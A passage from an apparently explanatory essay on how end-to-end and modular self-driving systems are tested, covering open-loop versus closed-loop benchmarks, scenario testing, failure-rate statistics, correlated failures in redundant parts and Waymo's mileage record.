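The open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and whenever they disagreed, the open-loop test was more optimistic. However, both networks were weak. Their developers had trained them on real video, and some of the simulated scenarios included snow, rain or fog. Autumn failed 46 of the 50 closed-loop tests, so it is not very surprising that it failed all 24 in which its open-loop error was large. The team's follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), again found that open-loop tests missed many safety violations.

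### How a small error grows

In one of the scenarios where the tests disagreed, Ul Haq and colleagues found an error of less than 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three models all make the same small mistake when the car is in the middle of the lane, which moves it 10 cm to the right in one second. They differ only in what they do when the car is already off centre. Model A corrects half of the existing offset every second, model B leaves it as it is, and model C, which has never trained on such images, increases it by half. If *x* is the offset in metres, then

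*x* (one second later) = *a* · *x* + 0.1

where *a* is 0.5 for model A, 1 for model B and 1.5 for model C.

| Seconds | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| 4 | 0.19 m | 0.40 m | 0.81 m |
| 6 | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 2.08 m |

Model A settles at 20 cm, while model C leaves the lane. If a good driver made the recording, almost every image shows the car in the middle of the lane. The three models behave identically there, so an open-loop test gives them the same score. The models differ in *a*, and measuring it requires images from off-centre positions. This is probably why the side cameras helped so much in the CARLA experiment. NVIDIA's team had shifted and rotated its training images for a similar reason.

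Drift is only one cause of disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists several others. An open-loop test may penalise a safe manoeuvre that differs from the human driver's, such as passing a parked van a little further to the left. Other road users in a recording cannot react to the model. Closed-loop results also depend on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking, and on chance events in the simulation.

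### Which of a detector's mistakes matter?

Engineers can score the detector in a modular or jointly trained system separately. The usual scores measure how many objects it finds and how accurately it places them, but largely leave out how a mistake would affect the car. Missing a pedestrian in the lane ahead can lower the score by the same amount as missing one on the far pavement.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed weighting mistakes by their effect on the plan. They trained a planner that takes the positions of surrounding objects and gives a probability for each place where the car might be over the next few seconds. They then ran it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's list, and measured how far the two sets of probabilities differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

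D = Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome given the true objects, *q* is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

In a simplified case with two outcomes, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of driving on when it has the true objects. If the detector misses the pedestrian ahead, the chances are reversed, and the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses only the person on the far pavement and the plan stays the same, the divergence is 0.

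This brings a component test closer to the purpose of the whole system, but the result depends on the planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, a detector that never finds one would still get a perfect score. The measure is still open-loop, because the recorded scene continues unchanged whatever the planner decides. It also cannot be applied to a monolithic model, which has no list of detected objects to replace.

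### What do current benchmarks predict?

For several years, developers tested end-to-end driving systems by comparing the paths the systems planned with human driving in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded trips. The usual score was the average distance between the two paths. A 2024 paper, *Is Ego Status All You Need?*, showed that a simple network could match the best scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic (recounted in Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). Most cars keep moving in roughly the same way for the next few seconds, so a good score didn't show that a system could interpret a scene.

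More recent benchmarks score the driving itself instead of its similarity to a recording. Bench2Drive runs a system in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA, covering 44 kinds of situation. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any violation.

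Published results that Wang and colleagues collected for 15 systems show that scores have risen quickly. UniAD, an influential jointly trained stack from 2023, had a driving score of 45.8 and a success rate of 16%. SparseDriveV2, from 2026, reached 89.2 and 70%. The highest success rate in the collection was 71.4%, so even the most successful system broke a rule or failed to finish on more than a quarter of the routes.

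Small differences between these scores mean little. The same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and one system, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 or 73.9 depending on how the rules treated slow driving. Guan and colleagues report that strong models can also get much worse when conditions change. They used Fail2Drive, a benchmark that compares performance before and after a controlled change to the situation.

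NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. The system receives real sensor recordings and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then calculates what would happen if the car followed this path while everyone else moved as recorded. The basic score is

NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

where NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan with full marks except for a progress value of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.92. If it leaves the drivable area, the score is 0.

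For eight systems, Wang and colleagues could compare NAVSIM scores with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive:

| System | NAVSIM score | Driving score in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The two rankings are similar. Four systems differ by one place and SafeDrive by two, so the squared differences add up to 8. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 · 8 / (8 · (8² − 1)), or 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The older distance measure predicted driving score far less well. A good predictor would have a rank correlation near −1, because a smaller distance error should go with better driving. For seven systems, the team reports −0.36, and the values it prints give only −0.14.

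NAVSIM therefore seems useful for separating good systems from poor ones, but this evidence comes from only eight systems, which also differ in their sensors and training data. NAVSIM's score is less informative about safety than about driving in general. The progress score alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for the collision-avoidance score, partly because the latter ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 across the eight systems.

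SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but ranked only fifth in closed loop. The team blames excessive caution, since a slow car can miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both ranked above it in closed loop. The team also says that the version of the scoring rules used for these results doesn't deduct points for slow driving.

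Open-loop results may predict closed-loop results more reliably within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the driverless taxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models of the same architecture were given more data and computing power. The pattern did not carry over to other architectures. A developer could therefore use open-loop results to track progress on one design, but would need closed-loop tests to compare it with another.

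### Dividing tests by skill or situation

If a system has no parts to test, engineers can divide its behaviour into skills and test each one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this for language software in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. Their method, CheckList, starts with a table that has a row for each skill, such as handling negation or recognising names, and a column for each of three kinds of test.

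For a program that decides whether a review is positive or negative, a minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers, such as "The food was not good". An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "The service was awful", which should not make the verdict more positive. The last two are forms of metamorphic testing.

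CheckList found faults that ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal. One team used it to find new bugs in its own commercial product, which it had already tested extensively. In a separate study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

Unlike a unit test, which checks one component, a test of a skill such as negation runs the entire model, so a failure doesn't show which part to repair, and retraining the model to fix the failure may damage other skills.

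The equivalent in driving is scenario-based testing, which divides driving into situations such as merging or crossing a junction. Each scenario specifies the road and the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and a program checks whether the car under test behaves safely. Some collisions are unavoidable, such as when a vehicle cuts in two metres ahead at high speed, and these crashes are weak evidence about the system being tested.

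In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used CCTest, a method for generating difficult situations that still have a safe solution. They measured how quickly each car could brake and accelerate in the simulator, used this to calculate the tightest situation in which it could still proceed safely, and tested situations around that limit.

For example, suppose a car approaching a junction at 4 m/s is 1.9 m away, just far enough to stop, when the light turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 3 seconds, then all directions are red for 2 seconds, so the car has to enter within 3 seconds and leave within 5. The junction is 20 m wide, so the car must cover 21.9 m to clear it. Transfuser, one of the systems in the study, never exceeded 4 m/s and would need about 5.5 seconds, so its only safe choice is to stop. A car that quickly reaches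 5 m/s would need about 4.5 seconds and may go if the road beyond the junction is clear.

### Two test methods, four autopilots

Li and colleagues tested four open-source systems with both CCTest and the CARLA Leaderboard, which sends a car along routes of roughly a kilometre through simulated traffic and calculates a score much like Bench2Drive's. Only one of them, MILE, turns sensor data directly into control commands. The others plan a path that a programmed controller follows, and InterFuser adds a programmed safety module. The Leaderboard scores come from four sets of routes:

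| System | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

The two methods revealed some of the same faults. Both showed that LMDrive often left its assigned route, for example by turning right where it should have gone straight.

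On the Leaderboard, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no collisions while merging, but CCTest found collisions for all four systems, both when merging and at junchions where they had to give way. CCTest deliberately places two cars in positions where it is hard to decide whether to wait or go, which rarely happens in random traffic.

CCTest also missed failures, because a system can pass a scenario without having the skill it was meant to test. InterFuser and MILE did well in the traffic-light tests, but further checks showed that they also drove through lights that were already red. They had crossed successfully during the yellow phase because they did not respond to the lights. The Leaderboard did record them running red lights. Similarly, LMDrive avoided collisions in the lane-change tests because it could not change lanes, even on an empty road.

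The Leaderboard's total scores also don't show who caused an accident. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in its ordinary traffic, but the tested system was penalised for those too. Transfuser came second overall despite causing the most accidents in ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues were assessing their own method, CCTest, against an older version of the Leaderboard, so their favourable view of it should be treated with some caution, although the faults it found in these systems are real.

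The same team had earlier run CCTest on four modular autopilots, including Apollo and Autoware. The modular and end-to-end systems had similar overall failure rates, so the comparison doesn't show that end-to-end driving is generally less safe. But the end-to-end systems had additional faults, such as leaving the road. None of them gave way safely at junctions with yield signs, while three of the four modular ones could.

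All four end-to-end systems sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one of the same kind. Apollo was the only modular system that did this. InterFuser, for instance, merged safely when there was little free road ahead but sometimes collided when there was more. Engineers test boundary values partly because they expect a system that copes at the limit to cope with easier cases too, but for these four end-to-end systems, passing a hard test didn't show that they would pass easier ones. Results also varied between identical tests. In one merging situation, five runs of InterFuser produced one safe wait, two safe merges and two collisions.

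These systems are slow, with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 m/s, and newer ones score much higher on current benchmarks, so the exact failure rates are out of date. However, the differences between the two test methods come from how each chooses and judges situations.

### Do passed skills add up?

Even testing a complete list of skills one by one wouldn't show how a system handles combinations of them. Bench2Drive's 44 kinds of situation form 946 pairs and 13,244 groups of three. Testers can't try all of these in every weather and at every speed, so they have to assume that a system that handles two situations separately will usually handle them together.

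Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption directly on language models in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked questions such as "What is the dialling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?" They also asked separately where she was born and what the dialling code of Mexico is. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it answers both parts correctly. If a model answers both parts of 100 questions correctly but fails 40 of the combined ones, the gap is 40%.

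The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models of that time, and it did not shrink with model size. Larger models recalled more single facts, but their ability to combine them improved more slowly. Prompting the models to write out the intermediate steps narrowed the gap. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) later removed questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, such as guessing a country from the sound of a name. When the models had to answer without writing out steps, the best ones combined about 80% of the facts they could recall if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year.

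These models are old, and current ones routinely reason in steps, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well today's systems answer such questions. The variation is more relevant to testing, because the same model could combine its knowledge reliably in one category and almost never in another, and its results on the separate questions did not predict this. Recalling facts is very different from steering, so it is an open question whether driving models have comparable gaps. Testers could find out by combining pairs of scenarios that a system passes separately, such as a cyclist on the right and a car cutting in from the left, and counting how often it fails the combination.

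Written-out steps may help because, as in layered verification, they make the intermediate result visible. A tester can then check whether the model identified Mexico before it looked for the dialling code. But the written steps may not match the calculation that produced the answer, a concern Guan and colleagues raise about driving systems that explain their decisions in words.

### Does the simulator match the road?

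Most of this evidence comes from simulators, so it applies to real cars only as far as the simulators resemble real driving. CARLA builds its scenes from programmed models of roads, vehicles and weather. Newer simulators are themselves learned models that generate what the sensors would record.

Waymo has adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Waymo's engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and rerun a recorded trip with the car acting differently. The company says it can simulate events too rare to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and that its scenes stay realistic even when the simulated car departs far from the original route. The announcement includes example videos but no measurements of how closely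 simulated driving matches real driving.

To match real driving, a simulator must generate images that affect the driving system as real ones would, model a car that brakes and turns as a real car does, and make other road users react plausibly. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Guan and colleagues note that developers have to validate the images and the behaviour of traffic separately.

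Ul Haq and colleagues measured how steering error changed when simulated images replaced real ones. They generated 100 simulated drives and matched 92 of them to stretches of real video with similar steering. Autumn's average error differed by about 0.7° between the real and simulated images, and Chauffeur's by about 2°. The team counted a pair as consistent if the errors differed by at most 2.5°. By that measure, 96.7% of the pairs were consistent for Autumn but only 68.5% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images in every inconsistent case, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones.

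The team concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute. This is rather generous, because 2.5° was also the pass mark in its open-loop test, so a smaller difference could still turn a pass into a fail. The result also shows that a simulator can suit one network much better than another, so developers need to repeat the comparison for their own system. Because the comparison was open-loop, it cannot show whether a simulated drive would end like a real one. Codevilla and colleagues likewise tested on real recordings only in open loop, and left unresolved whether their exact correlations would hold on real roads.

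Stronger evidence would come from running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, then counting how often the outcomes match. This is practical for a pedestrian dummy or a braking car but much harder for a tornado, so the simulator is hardest to check in the rare situations where developers need it most. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo calls closed-loop simulation critical because other traffic in a replay doesn't react to the car. It also writes that there is "no substitute" for real driverless miles, which reveal new situations that a simulation might leave out.

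## How much whole-system testing is needed when parts cannot be tested?

If engineers cannot test the parts of a system, they can run the whole system and count its failures. This works for any architecture, including a monolithic model, because it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *m* trials is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, testers commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

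(1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05

*m* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 / *m*. This is called the rule of three. If *m* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*m*. For example, 300 emergency stops without a failure give an upper bound of 1%. A car that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300.

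Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. US road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph:

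| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years at the US rate. Accepting a lower confidence level helps only a little. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would still require 64 million miles without a death.

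Developers could count near misses instead, such as moments when a safety driver has to take over. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubt that near misses predict accidents in rare, difficult cases. They also point out that a developer can collect easy miles on empty roads.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a target of one death per 10⁹ hours of driving, a thousandth of its rough figure for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a death, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph.

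### Why longer testing does not solve the problem

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Critical aircraft systems may need a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for flights of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

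Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on only 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each bug causes failures less often than the one before.

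Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how well failure-free operation predicts future reliability. If testers know only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence about the next million.

These limits apply equally to hand-written software. If a modular system is easier to validate, the advantage has to come from evidence about its parts.

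### How testing the parts could cost less

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that evidence about parts can vastly reduce the amount of data needed. Both work for Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But their argument is mathematical, so anyone can check its steps and assumptions.

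They begin with the number of trials needed to test a whole system. Suppose its makers want to know whether it fails with probability ε or 2ε. Even at the higher rate, it fails only once in 1/(2ε) trials on average. With far fewer trials than that, they will usually see no failures at either rate, so they can't tell which rate is correct. The number of trials therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

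Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua next split a failure into events that must all happen for it to occur. In their example, a car is in danger of hitting another vehicle if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 shows a vehicle in a dangerous position, and the detector misses a vehicle in 1 image in 10,000. If dangerous vehicles are no harder to detect than others, both events happen together in at most 1 image in 10 million. Testers can estimate the two separate rates from tens of thousands of images. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the assumption about detection reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close, and because unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead.

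The same reasoning applies to redundant parts. If a car has several ways to detect an obstacle, it misses the obstacle only when all of them fail. Their failures don't have to be perfectly independent. An event A is *c*-approximately independent of an event B if

P(A given B) ≤ *c* · P(A)

In words, B makes A at most *c* times as likely. If there are *T* parts and each one's failure is *c*-approximately independent of the failures before it, then

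P(all *T* parts fail) ≤ *c*ᵀ · (product of their failure probabilities)

If three parts each fail once in a million trials and *c* = 1.1, the probability that all three fail together is at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Testing the whole system could never give such a low figure in practice. Suppose testers run the three parts on a million examples and see no failures. If they treat the system as a single unit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on its failure rate. The product bound, with the same *c* and an overall confidence of 95%, is below 10⁻¹⁶.

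Finally, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua return to the complete car, which has several subsystems, such as one that avoids vehicles and one that avoids pedestrians. Provided that the chance of all of them working is at least one half, they prove that

P(car fails) ≤ 2 · (sum of the subsystems' failure probabilities) + P(car fails when every subsystem works)

The last item is called the residual term. The argument therefore depends on both *c* and the residual term being small, and the mathematics cannot establish either condition.

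The 2016 paper also claims that end-to-end learning can require exponentially more training examples, but its proof mostly concerns how much testing is needed to check a finished system. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies training directly, using a mathematical model of language models that produce an answer in *T* steps. The number of examples needed did not depend on *T* if the training data included every intermediate step, but could grow up to linearly with *T* if the data included only final answers. In both cases, the number rose roughly as 1/ε as the permitted error rate ε fell, so very high reliability still requires many examples even when the data includes the intermediate steps.

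### Do the parts fail independently?

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the argument to a car's sensing. Three subsystems with different technologies each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A wrong decision therefore requires at least two subsystems to make the same mistake. If each one misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and raises a false alarm with probability at most *p*, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

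6 · *c* · *p*²

The 6 comes from three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake. For *c* = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *p* can be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is why the paper gives around 10⁵ examples for each subsystem instead of 10⁹ for the whole system. By the rule of three, each subsystem would need about 230,000 hours without a mistake.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) made a similar calculation for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. If two independent sensing channels each fail once in 10⁴ hours, they fail together once in 10⁸ hours. Weast compares this with the 30 billion miles he says are needed to demonstrate one failure in 10⁷ hours directly, but at the stated speed of 30 mph, 10⁷ hours is 300 million miles. The comparison therefore exaggerates the saving by a factor of 100.

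Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend near-independence with examples. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in different ways: a camera may miss an object, while lidar may report one that isn't there. These are plausible reasons to expect a fairly small *c*, but they do not measure it.

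A moderate error in *c* does little harm. If *c* is 10 instead of 1, the hours needed for each subsystem rise by a factor of √10, to about 730,000. A shared cause of failure does much more harm. Suppose two parts each fail once in 10⁵ hours, and 1% of those failures have a cause that disables both parts, such as a type of obstacle missing from both sets of training data. If the failures were independent, both parts would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the shared cause alone gives a rate of 10⁻⁷, so *c* is about 1,000.

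| Failure rate of each part, per hour | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if 1% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |

When two parts can fail from a shared cause, making each part ten times more reliable makes the pair only ten times more reliable, instead of a hundred times. To reach a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each part could fail no more than once in 10⁷ hours, and demonstrating that would take 30 million hours without a failure.

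Testers would probably not notice the shared cause. In Butler and Finelli's example, which uses the same rates of 10⁻⁵ for each part and 10⁻⁷ for joint failures, there is about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years of continuous testing. Engineers might then conclude that the parts are independent and claim a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low. To rule this out, they would have to measure the joint failure rate, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Experiments therefore can't establish independence in extremely reliable systems, though they can disprove it in fairly unreliable ones.

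### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment of this kind did disprove independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

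Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much more closely linked than this average suggests. One program failed 323 times, and another, from the other university, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3, but the second program failed on all 323 inputs where the first did, so *c* for this pair is over 1,000. Other pairs never failed together.

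Several of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180° as well as 0°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce such faults much.

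The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run together and vote, criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had originally warned that multiplying failure rates can overstate the method's benefit, but did not call the method useless.

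N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by one model, or by models with similar training data, share an obvious source of mistakes, so users would need to count how often versions fail together instead of assuming that they rarely do.

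The 1986 result doesn't carry over directly to cars. A camera and a radar differ physically in a way that two programmers do not, so their *c* could be much smaller. But if developers record both sensors' training data on the same trips and use the same labels, a situation missing from one set will be missing from the other too.

### What if every part works and the car still fails?

The residual term may be an even bigger problem than correlated failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that it is close to zero and give an exploding tyre as an example. But it also includes every failure that the parts' specifications don't cover, such as a missing requirement, a mix-up of units at an interface or an unexpected interaction. Missing or faulty requirements were among the main causes of the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied and the incidents that Prokop collected. Knight and Leveson add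 that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components, and that their own small programs could not show such faults.

Suppose a car has ten subsystems that each fail with probability 10⁻¹², and the car also fails with probability 10⁻⁷ when all ten work. The formula gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the subsystems and 10⁻⁷ for the residual term, so almost all the risk lies in failures that no subsystem test can detect. To show by testing that the residual term is below 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to run the whole car for about 3 × 10⁹ trials, as they would for a monolithic model. The modular argument avoids this testing only if they have another good reason to believe the residual term is tiny.

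Redundancy also doesn't require a modular car. A single monolithic model could not benefit from the product bound, but two end-to-end models, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, could in principle do so if their failures were nearly independent.

Test results can also be combined more cautiously, without assuming independence. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) consider a car that brakes for stationary objects on a straight road. As the car approaches an object, its detector makes several distance estimates, and the car hits the object only if all of them are too high to trigger the brakes in time. Since successive images are similar, the errors may well occur together. The team therefore uses the smallest individual error probability instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the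 estimates can't all be wrong more often than the most reliable one is.

In their example, the car meets less than one object per 100 km, and the probability that one of the estimates is wrong is below 0.001, so collisions happen less than once in 100,000 km. By the rule of three, demonstrating this collision rate on the road would take about 300,000 km without a collision, while demonstrating the error probability would take only about 3,000 approaches to an object without a detection error. Engineers can stage those approaches on a test track if the objects resemble those on real roads, and estimate separately how often the car meets an object.

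Much of this saving comes from staging a rare situation instead of waiting for it. The developers of an end-to-end car can do that too, by driving the complete car towards 3,000 obstacles. But they have no contracts to limit retesting, so they have to repeat the whole series after every update.

### What can Waymo's mileage establish?

Driverless miles have become much easier to collect since 2016. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total through March at about 220 million, so the company added around 50 million miles in three months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive that far.

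Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
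| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |

Chance is not a realistic explanation for these differences. Even for the most serious crashes, where 58 were expected and three occurred, the 95% upper limit is about 7.8, or 13% of the expected count.

The comparison is only as good as the human benchmark, which Waymo bases on driving on surface streets. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results don't show how the system would perform on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

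The mileage is still too small to establish the death rate. At the US average, about three people would die in 271 million miles of driving. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The US average is also a poor benchmark for city driving because it includes motorcycles, lorries and all kinds of roads. At 30 mph, 271 million miles takes about 9 million hours, which is 0.3% of what the rule of three requires for the target of one death per 10⁹ hours.

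Waymo combines a small number of large learned models with a separate system that checks every planned path, so its record isn't a test of a monolithic model either. Waymo also relies on simulation as well as road miles. Its record is good evidence that a car with a large learned component can drive more safely than people in these areas, but it doesn't show that whole-system testing alone would have been enough before the cars carried passengers.

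The total also combines many versions of the software, as Waymo continually retrains its models and validates the new versions. This is a problem because the rule of three applies to a system that stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that changing even one line of planning code means starting the count again, because the change could have introduced a new failure.

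Suppose the current version has driven only the most recent 50 million miles. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so an 82% reduction would still be obvious. But 50 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the US average. Waymo could check each new version for common crashes using that version's own miles, but it would need miles from older versions to support any claim about deaths.

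Ignoring all the older miles seems too strict, since successive versions probably share much of their training data and hardware, but counting them in full is too generous because an update can introduce new errors. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, treats the assumption that nothing changes as the best possible case. This assumption is useful because some safety claims are too optimistic even when it holds. The post also recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had from other evidence.

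On this approach, miles driven before an update count to the extent that developers can show the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. For an end-to-end model, this means comparing the old and new versions on tests of the whole system. Such tests can reveal a large change in common situations but are unlikely to reveal a new fault that kills someone once in 100 million miles.

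## Can a neural network be proved correct as a unit?

Road tests and simulations only sample the situations a system might face, whereas a proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. If developers could prove that a whole network meets its specification, they could treat it as one verified unit, and it would matter less that it has no smaller units inside.

Such a proof involves a trained network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a limit on the output. It establishes that

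*f*(*x*) ≤ limit, for every *x* in *X*

For a steering network, *X* might contain every image that differs from one recorded image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The proof might show that the steering angle stays between 4° and 6° for all of these images. It would cover only those images and one set of weights, so developers would have to repeat it after retraining, although the process is mostly automated.

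Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers. A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in *X* that breaks the limit), or run out of time or memory before finding either.

### Bounding the output

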